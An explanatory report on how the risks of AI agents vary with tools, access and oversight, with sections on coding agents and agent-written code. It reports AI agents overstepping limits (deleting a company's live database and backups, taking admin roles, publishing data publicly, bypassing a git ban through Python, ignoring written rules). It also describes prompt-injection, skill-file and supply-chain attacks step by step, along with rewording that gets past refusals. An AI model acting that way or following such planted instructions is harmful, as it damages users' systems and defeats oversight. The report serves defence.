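# How the risks of AI agents differ between coding, customer service, tool connections and agent-to-agent communication

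## What determines how much harm an AI agent can do?

An AI agent is a language model that plans a step, acts through a software tool, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. Organisations use agents to edit code, answer customers and process documents. The same model can be used for all of these tasks, but the possible harm differs widely between them, mostly because of the system around the model. For example, a model that answers questions from a public help page can give a wrong answer, but if it is also connected to a payment system, it can give away money.

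### How an agent works

An agent's model only takes in text or images and produces text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software. A harness runs the loop, carries out the model's actions and applies approval rules. Tools are the functions the harness can call, such as a database search or a payment. Memory is text that the harness stores and gives back to the model later, sometimes after weeks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses a separate term, "scaffold", for tools and memory. An operator can build tools into the harness or connect them through MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Agents can exchange tasks with other agents through A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google introduced in April 2025.

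Suppose an employee asks an agent to find an unpaid invoice and remind the customer. The harness combines the operator's standing instructions, a list of tools and the employee's request into one text and gives it to the model. The model returns text that names a tool, such as a search of the invoice database, and the values to pass to it. The harness checks whether its rules allow the call and may ask a person to approve it. If the call is allowed, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

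Nothing happens in the outside world until the harness acts on the model's output, so the operator can step in before then. But everything the agent reads, including the customer's emails, goes into the same block of text as its instructions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a harness provides no isolation by itself. On a developer's laptop, the harness's commands may reach whatever the laptop can reach unless something else confines them.

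### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In a prompt injection attack, someone gets their own instructions into the model's input, and the model follows them against the wishes of its principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The attacker can type the instructions to the agent (direct prompt injection) or plant them in content the agent reads while working (indirect prompt injection). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into embarrassing its vendor. He warns that developers who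 confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's values to the database engine separately, so the engine can never run a value as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

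Developers mark who is speaking with role tags around text such as user messages and tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested how much those tags count inside the model. It wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to recognise the tag alone. When a text's style conflicted with its tag, the probes detected the role that matched the style. According to the paper, injected text that imitates a trusted role registers internally as that role and gains its privileges.

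It is unclear whether this is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that attacks cannot be prevented entirely, but only for models that lack an enforced separation between control text and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists ways to enforce that separation, such as data blocks the model cannot execute and outside policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. Neither paper shows how often attacks work in practice.

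Tests of defences against prompt injection have given conflicting results. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarised a test in which fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks as they went. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports far better results from a test by the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with an automated check on their actions, while the same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. This is good evidence that models now differ a lot, but weaker evidence that the problem is solved, because Anthropic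 commissioned the test and the attacks had been tuned to an older Claude model. Nobody adapted them to the system under test, whereas the researchers broke the earlier defences by adapting their attacks.

### Limiting what a tricked agent can do

David C proposes that designers treat the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer should ask what would happen if an attacker controlled the agent's tools directly. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that an agent reading someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. For example, an agent that reads mail from strangers would have only the tools one would give a stranger.

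This follows the older principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, explains that the principle is difficult to apply to agents because their tasks arrive in everyday language and change during the conversation. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions in advance.

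Agents also do not limit themselves to the minimum access a task needs unless prompted. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools, including a shell that runs any command. In 40% of runs, the agent used the shell when reading and writing files would have been enough. In 90% of runs, it followed instructions planted in a repository file. Each figure comes from ten runs, so the exact percentages mean little, but someone clearly has to impose limits from outside the agent.

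An agent's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider's content can influence it, and its control surface is all the points at which an operator can restrict, check, record or stop what it does. Connecting an agent to an inbox enlarges its attack surface, but doesn't enlarge its control surface unless the operator adds a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for a reference monitor, a program outside the model that compares every action with a policy and that no action can bypass. In one of the paper's cases, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before many network commands but exempted ping, a routine connection test. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent leak secrets through the address lookup that ping performs.

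### Six factors that fix the risk profile

A deployment's risk profile is the set of harms it can cause, with their likelihood, severity and reversibility. A better model makes harm less likely, but six features of the set-up determine how bad the harm can get and who can trigger it.

How much harm an AI agent can do depends partly on who can put text in front of it. Few people can attack an agent that reads only files written by a few employees, whereas anyone with the address can try to attack one that reads email. If the agent has memory, an attacker's text can continue to affect it in later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the app's stored memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

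An agent can leak only what it can read, and the other harm it can do depends on what it can change or send. Even loading an image from a web address sends information to whoever runs that address. In July, Willison (2026) described another way to leak data, which the researcher Ayush Paul found in Claude's web-reading tool. The tool refused addresses that the model had made up but accepted links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site of alphabetical links, and the agent spelled out its user's name by following them letter by letter. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

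The harm an agent can do also depends on whether its actions can be reversed. Anthropic's severity scale runs from 0, for a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. OpenAI suggests looking for the "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Reading data can be irreversible too. If an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, approving each reply does not undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or block other ways the record might leak.

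The fifth factor is who checks an action before it takes effect, and a human check may be much less effective than operators assume. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own code, so the gap between human and automated checks could be smaller in real work. Still, real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People probably pay more attention when an agent asks them about fewer, larger decisions.

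The last factor is the number of copies running. A hundred copies of one agent share the same blind spots, unlike a hundred different employees, and each conversation gives an attacker another try. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

### Attack, error and overreach

An AI agent can cause harm because of an outside attacker, because it makes a mistake, or because it exceeds its instructions. Any of these could lead to the same result, such as a deleted database. Attackers look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly, so even a rare failure matters. Mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file or confusing two customers, become more numerous the more an agent is used.

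Overreach is harder to spot because the action often helps complete the task. Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. When an employee asked for read-only billing access, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped both actions. OpenAI offers a hypothetical invoice agent that finds a software subscription about to lapse and renews it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

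A filter for planted instructions does nothing about the last two sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends controls on the action itself, which apply whatever the cause. This seems right, but it leaves a large gap because a control enforces only the policy someone wrote down. A payment limit, for example, would let the subscription renewal through. According to the paper, checking that a policy captures what people intended is an open research problem.

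### Two rules of thumb

In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of agent capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending them private data, and the remedy is to remove one of the capabilities.

The rule works well against theft, but it covers only theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and has no way to send anything out passes the test, even if it can delete records. Willison acknowledged this limit in November 2025. It is also difficult to block every way an agent can send data out, as the alphabetical links showed. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, uses fixed rules to restrict ChatGPT's outbound requests. Willison praised it because no model decides which requests to allow.

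Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Meta based the idea partly on the trifecta and partly on a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser. According to *Chromium Docs*, as relayed by Willison (2025), browser code may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's rule, an email assistant must read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

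Adding "change state" covers the deletion case, but the rule still has gaps. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent with [B] and [C], which satisfies the rule because it reads only vetted material. It can change production systems quickly with little human involvement, so a single mistake could still take a service down. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges. The exception for human approval relies on the kind of check that 86% of Anthropic's testers failed. The limit also applies per session, which assumes that nothing harmful carries over from earlier sessions, but the attack on ChatGPT's memory shows that it can.

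Both rules are useful as a minimum defence against injection. Neither covers how many copies of an agent run or whether the effect can be undone, so passing them is a poor guide to the size of a loss.

### One model in two jobs

A hypothetical shop puts a model on its website. At first, the harness gives the model one tool, which fetches the public help page. Later, the shop adds a tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds of up to £50 without human approval.

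| Factor | Help page only | With refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Who can put text in front of it | Any customer | Any customer |
| What it can read | A public page | Orders and contact details |
| What it can change or send | Replies | Replies and payments |
| Can the effect be undone? | Usually, with a correction | Often not, once the money has gone |
| Who checks first | Nobody | Nobody, up to £50 |
| Copies running | 200 | 200 |

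Three of the six factors changed, and the other three became more dangerous even though they did not change. The model is no easier to trick than before, but with 200 conversations open, one phrase that reliably triggers a refund could cost £10,000 before anyone checks the accounts. An attacker might claim that a manager has approved the payment, but the agent might also refund the wrong order by mistake, or pay to settle a complaint that it should have passed to staff.

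The refund agent has all three of Meta's properties, so the Rule of Two requires supervision. The trifecta is less useful here because it concerns data theft. If the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's own orders, there is little private data to steal, but an attacker can still trick the agent into issuing refunds.

A better design puts ordinary code inside the refund tool. The code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount does not exceed the price paid and that no earlier refund exists. It also enforces a daily limit across all 200 copies, which caps the loss even if someone fools the model. But the code cannot verify that the item arrived broken, so a customer who lies about that can still get a refund.

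## How can a coding agent damage the systems it works on?

A coding agent's main tool is usually a shell, which runs any command a developer could type, so the damage the agent can do depends mostly on what the shell can access. The agent needs the shell to build the program, run tests and install missing components, and nobody can list in advance every command those jobs will take. This makes a shell harder to limit with ordinary code than a tool that does one thing, such as issuing refunds.

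### What the agent inherits

When a developer starts an agent on a laptop, the operating system treats the agent's commands as the developer's own. The agent can therefore find and use the developer's secrets and login credentials, as Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*. It can also read folders unrelated to the project, connect to outside servers, and use a cloud key that someone left in a settings file years ago.

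Goel calls this ambient authority, meaning power that a program gets from the environment it runs in, whether or not its task requires it. In one of his small tests, the agent exposed secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs. In another, a script that the agent ran in a build pipeline sent secrets to an outside address in all ten runs.

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test new code, package it and often publish it. These jobs run on other machines with their own credentials, which sometimes give access to live systems. For this reason, Goel describes pipelines as amplifiers of privilege. An agent in a locked-down container with no password for a live system may still be able to start a job that has one.

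### From planted text to a command

An outsider can exploit this access by planting instructions where the agent will read them. If the model follows them, the harness runs the resulting shell command with the developer's permissions. The attack doesn't require a software bug, and software projects have many places to put the text.

A coding agent can damage a system by following instructions that an attacker has planted in a file. Many coding agents look in the project folder for a plain text file, often called AGENTS.md, and do what it says. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a malicious one on a customer's computer. The 13-kilobyte file looked like routine engineering guidelines but included an instruction to install a malicious package. Websites can save files to the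 Downloads folder without asking, so an attacker can put such a file there and wait for the developer to open an agent in that folder.

In Forever's tests, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts if it already trusted the Downloads folder because the user had worked there before. For Claude Code, the researchers had to write a different file, which redirected the agent's requests to a server they controlled and gave them the user's login token. This worked about half the time. Most of the Codex tests used a harmless stand-in for the malware. Forever sells software that blocks these attacks.

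Attackers can also reach a coding agent through issues, which are bug reports or requests on a code-hosting site such as GitHub. Anyone can write an issue on a public project, and some projects now have an agent read and sort each new one.

Dependencies, which are packages of other people's code, may run a script as soon as they are installed, so an agent can cause damage just by choosing a malicious package. In Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. Configuration files can also run commands without a model's involvement. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm that wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and other tools, some of which run commands as soon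 as a developer opens the folder, so a more cautious model would not prevent the damage.

Skill files are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a particular kind of job. Developers download them from public registries or copy them from colleagues, and usually check them less carefully than they would a code library.

### What agents do with a malicious skill file

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how two agents respond to malicious skill files. They took 471 attack commands from Atomic Red Team, a library that security teams use to rehearse known attacks. Six language models each described every command as a routine chore, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented the command as a mandatory "preflight" step before any coding could begin.

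The researchers then asked the agent to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of the files. The harness approved every action automatically and stopped after 120 seconds. Across 5,629 completed runs, Google's Gemini CLI was tricked by the file 95.5% to 96.1% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen Code 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three judge models, and the upper figure adds runs in which a fixed rule found a clear promise to run the command.

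The agents explicitly recognised an attack in only 1.99% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the step or moved on to the web app without it. Qwen Code was more resistant than Gemini CLI to commands that send data out of the machine, apparently because such commands look out of place in a small coding job. These attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against Qwen Code and 95.5% of the time against Gemini CLI.

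The study counted an attack as successful once the agent said it would run the command. A separate check confirmed that the command had actually run in only one of the 5,629 cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the short time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which is plausible, but it means the study measured compliance rather than damage. The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. One judge model alone would have put it at 22.4% and another at 94.8%, although a human who labelled a sample without seeing the judges' votes arrived at an overall rate of 70.9%.

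The study used one coding task and one style of disguise, and the task told the agent to look at the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The study is good evidence that these two agents rarely treat a skill file as suspect, but it doesn't show how likely an agent is to encounter a malicious one. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630.

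### Refusing a request and then carrying it out

In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran agents in disposable containers. They judged each attempt by the commands that ran and the files that changed, which the skill-file study could not measure, and ignored what the agent said about it.

They started with unsafe operations from an existing benchmark, some written as code and others as plain descriptions, and asked the agent to perform each one directly. Then a second model rewrote the request as a testing or debugging job. If the agent refused, the second model changed the story around the request. If the agent accepted but failed, it changed the procedure. The two commercial products in the test gave these results:

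| Agent and form of request | Refused when asked directly | Carried out when asked directly | Carried out after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, code | 17% | 80% | 97% |
| Codex CLI, description | 14% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Code, code | 28% | 70% | 92% |
| Claude Code, description | 34% | 61% | 87% |

Most of the refusals disappeared once the request looked like ordinary engineering work. A more basic problem for anyone relying on refusals is that the agents carried out most of the operations even when asked plainly. Some of this compliance may be reasonable, since a developer is entitled to delete files on their own machine. The models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

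The paper's main comparison appears to contain an error. Ge and colleagues report an average refusal rate of 44.36% for direct requests in code form, and compare it with a 73.61% success rate after rewording. But in their results for the 12 research set-ups, 44.36% is the average share of direct requests that the agents carried out, and the average refusal rate works out at about 34%. Rewording therefore raised the rate of successful unsafe actions from 44% to 74%, which is still a large increase.

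Much of the attackers' success came from being able to see the result and try again. In one set-up with GPT-4o, disguising the attack without any feedback cut refusals from 38% to 8% but raised successful attacks by less than one percentage point. With feedback and retries, the success rate rose from 60% to 94%.

The attacker in this test also wrote the agent's whole task, which gives more control over the agent than hiding a line in a file. This setup is realistic mainly when an outsider's text becomes the task, such as when an agent works through public bug reports.

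### How an issue title led to a software release

In December 2025 the makers of Cline, a coding agent, set up another agent to sort the issues on their GitHub page. According to Cline's post-mortem, the sorting agent ran on Claude, had access to a shell, and read issues that any GitHub user could open. An instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run commands.

On GitHub itself, the agent could do little more than read the code and write to issues. But it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Anyone who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache for that job to pick up, and the job held the publishing credentials. Khan, who discovered the flaw, adds in *Clinejection* (2026) that the nightly credentials could also publish the main product, because the software marketplaces gave both the same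 access.

Khan tested the attack only on a copy of the project, according to the AI Incident Database. Someone else then copied the wording of his public demonstration into a real issue, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. On 17 February 2026 an unauthorised version of Cline appeared on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and stayed up for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, on the machines of people who downloaded it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker got the publishing token, so that step is an inference.

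The sorting agent didn't need a shell, and a tool that could only add labels and post comments would have stopped the attack at its first step. OpenAI made the same mistake as Cline in its Codex project. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a similar route from a prompt injection in the job that labelled Codex issues, through a sandbox escape and a poisoned cache, towards the published Codex package.

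Attackers can also replace the agent itself. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered malicious versions of the Claude Code extension, which may have affected up to 5,000 users, according to Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*.

### A deletion nobody asked for

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and backups with a single API call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental firms lost reservations and that some could not find records of people arriving to collect cars.

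Accounts of the cause differ. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* reports that the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, found an access token that nobody at the company knew had such broad powers, and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS gave the agent access to Railway and that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources. Landymore warns that the founder's story relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. That explanation is also model output and can't replace a log.

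It is clearer how the agent was able to delete the data than why it did so. The token allowed deletion of live data, and Railway's interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The founder says he had also written safety rules into the project's configuration. Vyskočil and colleagues report that agents sometimes disobey such rules, apologise, and then disobey them again, so written rules are not a reliable safeguard.

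A coding agent's errors can also do damage quickly on a developer's own machine. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code destroyed his work in under two minutes. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders.

### Sandboxes and network limits

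A sandbox confines the agent's commands to chosen folders and connections. It works equally well against attackers and mistakes, because the same limits apply to every command, whether or not it is harmful. If an agent runs in a container that holds only a copy of one project, a runaway deletion can destroy only that copy.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Developers in a hurry are likely to add more exceptions to the sandbox's restrictions than they remove.

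The agent also must not control the boundary. In Forever's attack on Claude Code, the attacker's server could impersonate the model and order the agent to work outside its sandbox. Vyskočil and colleagues go further and argue that no valuable key should be inside the container, even the one the agent uses to pay for its own model. A program outside the container can attach that key to each request instead. They assume that the agent can't escape the container, which is usually fair, but Worty and Madder's attack included an escape from Codex's sandbox.

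A sandbox also does not protect the machine on which someone installs it. In October 2026, attackers poisoned the package that developers use to connect to Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malware ran during installation on developers' computers and build servers, outside Tensorlake's isolated environments.

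Network limits restrict which addresses the agent can contact. They matter most for theft, because stolen data has to be sent somewhere, but they can also stop an agent from downloading an attacker's program. However, a coding agent needs package libraries and code-hosting sites, and any site that accepts uploads can receive stolen files. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to share a script through GitHub's public snippet service. An operator who allows all of GitHub also allows this. It is safer to allow downloads only from a fixed list and uploads only to the project's own repository. Neither limit prevents the agent from damaging files it can already reach.

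### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires quickly is of little use to a thief. Since July 2025, npm has offered Trusted Publishing, a system that replaces stored passwords. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity to npm, which then issues a credential that expires within minutes.

The Cline case shows the benefit of short-lived credentials. Khan says the vulnerability ended on 9 February, and the unauthorised release came eight days later. If the attacker took the token from the pipeline before that date, it still worked more than a week afterwards. A token that expired within minutes would have been useless by then.

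However, short-lived credentials don't help if an attacker can obtain a fresh one. Until GitHub changed the system in October 2026, npm identified a repository by its name rather than its permanent number, so anyone who registered an abandoned name could publish the package tied to it. Help Net Security reports that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable to this. In September, an attacker with access to a maintainer's account edited the release workflow and published a malicious version with valid build records. In that attack, "push access was publish access", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. An agent that is allowed to push code to a main branch with automatic releases can also publish packages.

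A credential's permissions therefore matter at least as much as its lifetime. The PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds to cause the loss. A token limited to the test system would have prevented it, even if the token had never expired. Goel notes that limiting tokens this way requires more infrastructure to manage them and makes more jobs fail because their token is too narrow.

### Why people approve almost everything

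The traditional safeguard is to ask the developer before each command. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic report. This rate explains how users become careless, though it doesn't prove that they are, since most commands are safe. If a developer sees a hundred prompts a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, clicking "approve" without reading is the right answer for about ten days at a stretch, and it saves time every day. Anthropic's paid testers behaved much as this would predict, refusing fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

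Each approval prompt is also hard to judge because it shows a command, often a long one, but may leave out what makes the command dangerous, such as which database a password opens.

People then start removing the permission prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many of the users' rules covered whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python script can run any other command. Scripts can also get around lists of forbidden commands. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that bypassed a ban on the version-control program git by calling it from a Python script.

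Human approval still makes sense for rare and serious actions, such as deleting a live database. The service that holds the data is a good place for the approval prompt, since a developer cannot switch it off along with the agent's own prompts.

### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model decides whether each risky command may run. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no check. A fast filter checks everything else and blocks anything doubtful, and a slower review then allows most of what the filter blocked by mistake.

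The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This partly answers Vyskočil and colleagues' objection that an attacker who can trick one model can trick two. Text planted in those files or pages cannot directly reach the reviewing model, although it can still steer the agent towards a command that looks harmless.

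In Anthropic's early tests, the full system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In these cases, the classifier usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

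Later results are better. Apollo Research, a safety firm working with Anthropic, attacked the system with synthetic examples, and the system's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. Users at that time chose whether to use auto mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

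The classifier is clearly an improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but Anthropic accepts that it may be a step back for those who read every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment, and the company advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Backups

Backups limit the harm when other safeguards fail, but only if the agent cannot delete them. A single call deleted PocketOS's database and its recent backups, leaving the company with a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data. In July, Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a live database for a test one. Antipov (2026) writes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that backups restored only part of the data. A useful backup is recent, is stored under an account the agent doesn't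 use, and has been successfully restored in a test.

Developers can use version control to restore source code that an agent has damaged, provided the agent cannot rewrite the history on the server. They cannot use it to restore databases or work they had not yet saved to it.

Restoring a backup doesn't undo the theft of a secret, so the owner has to cancel the stolen credential, which can itself be risky. The malware in the Tensorlake package monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, under some conditions, could wipe the victim's home directory if someone cancelled one. A victim of that malware should disconnect the infected machine and make sure a clean copy of its files exists before cancelling any credentials.

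## What risks does agent-written code carry into production?

Code that an agent writes keeps running after the agent has stopped. A sandbox limits what the agent can do while it works, but the finished code runs outside the sandbox as part of a product, with that product's permissions. A web shop's server, for example, usually holds the database password and answers requests from anyone on the internet. If the agent left out a security check, a stranger may find the gap months later without ever interacting with the agent.

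An agent can write insecure code without anyone tricking it, so defences against prompt injection don't prevent this. The user describes a feature, and the agent has to work out for itself what would make it safe. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that opens ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder. A user who tries the importer with ordinary archives will see nothing wrong with it.

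### Common defects

One common defect is a missing login check. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, describes a test in which an agent had to make the error log of Home Assistant, a home-automation program, available over the web. The easy way is to serve the log as a static file, but Home Assistant's web server doesn't require a login for static files. Anyone on the network could then read the log, which may contain sensitive data. Of all the agents that Compagna's firm, Endor Labs, had tested, only Claude Code with the model Fable 5.1 avoided the mistake.

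A security check can also leak information. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, had an agent write the password check for Django, a popular web framework. When there was no usable password to compare, the agent's code returned an answer immediately instead of taking the usual time. An attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist. An agent can also write a check that verifies nothing, for example by trusting a field in the request that marks the sender as an administrator.

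Agent-written code can also expose secret keys. The quickest way to connect a program to a payment service is to paste the service's key into the code. Everyone who can read the code then has the key, and the project's version history keeps it even after someone deletes the line. Zhao and colleagues cite incidents in which agent-written software exposed keys in plain text, although such incidents can't show how common the mistake is.

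Agents also choose unsafe defaults when a request leaves out a detail. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent writes a service that runs a system command to attach a storage drive. The instructions describe what the command must do but not how to start it. If the agent's code passes a user's text through a shell, the user can add their own command. Attaching drives often requires administrator rights, so the added command could run with those rights too. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never wrote secure code when security depended on an unstated policy.

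### How an attacker profits from an invented package name

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The mistake is harmless until someone creates a package with that name, an attack known as slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes how it works:

1. The attacker asks a popular model many ordinary programming questions and collects the package names in its answers.
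2. The attacker registers a name that doesn't exist and uploads a malicious package under it. Uploads to npm and to PyPI, the main library of Python packages, are free, and neither library reviews a newcomer's first upload.
3. Later, a developer gives the same model, or a related one, a similar task.
4. The model produces the same name.
5. The developer or the agent installs the package.
6. The attacker's code runs on the developer's machine, and may end up in the finished product as well.

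Until an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, the installation fails and the agent has a chance to correct itself. Afterwards, the installation succeeds, so the agent has less reason to suspect a mistake. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can choose which names to register by collecting the ones that models invent most often. Churilov estimates that the model queries needed to search for such names on a large scale would cost about $1,160.

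In a study presented in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to measure how often models name packages that do not exist. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and checked the package names against the live libraries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one of these. The best commercial models have therefore barely improved since 2024, but the one open model in the test, from DeepSeek, has caught up with them.

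All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several companies' models, though the libraries' own rules block some of the names. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the study, or about 1%. At least one of the 25 carried malware, but researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

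Churilov tested single answers from five models that could not look anything up, none of which is now its maker's best. An agent that can search a package library should make fewer mistakes. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that giving models retrieved package information cut the average rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. The starting rate was high because some of the eight models tested were very small. However, a search only shows that a package exists, so it does not rule out one published by an attacker. A list of packages the organisation has already approved is a stronger defence.

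### How often working code is also secure

Several research groups now test the same code for both function and security. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write the server side of 28 small web applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The researchers tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. About 60% of the programs written by OpenAI's o1 worked, the highest share of any model. Across the models, attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs.

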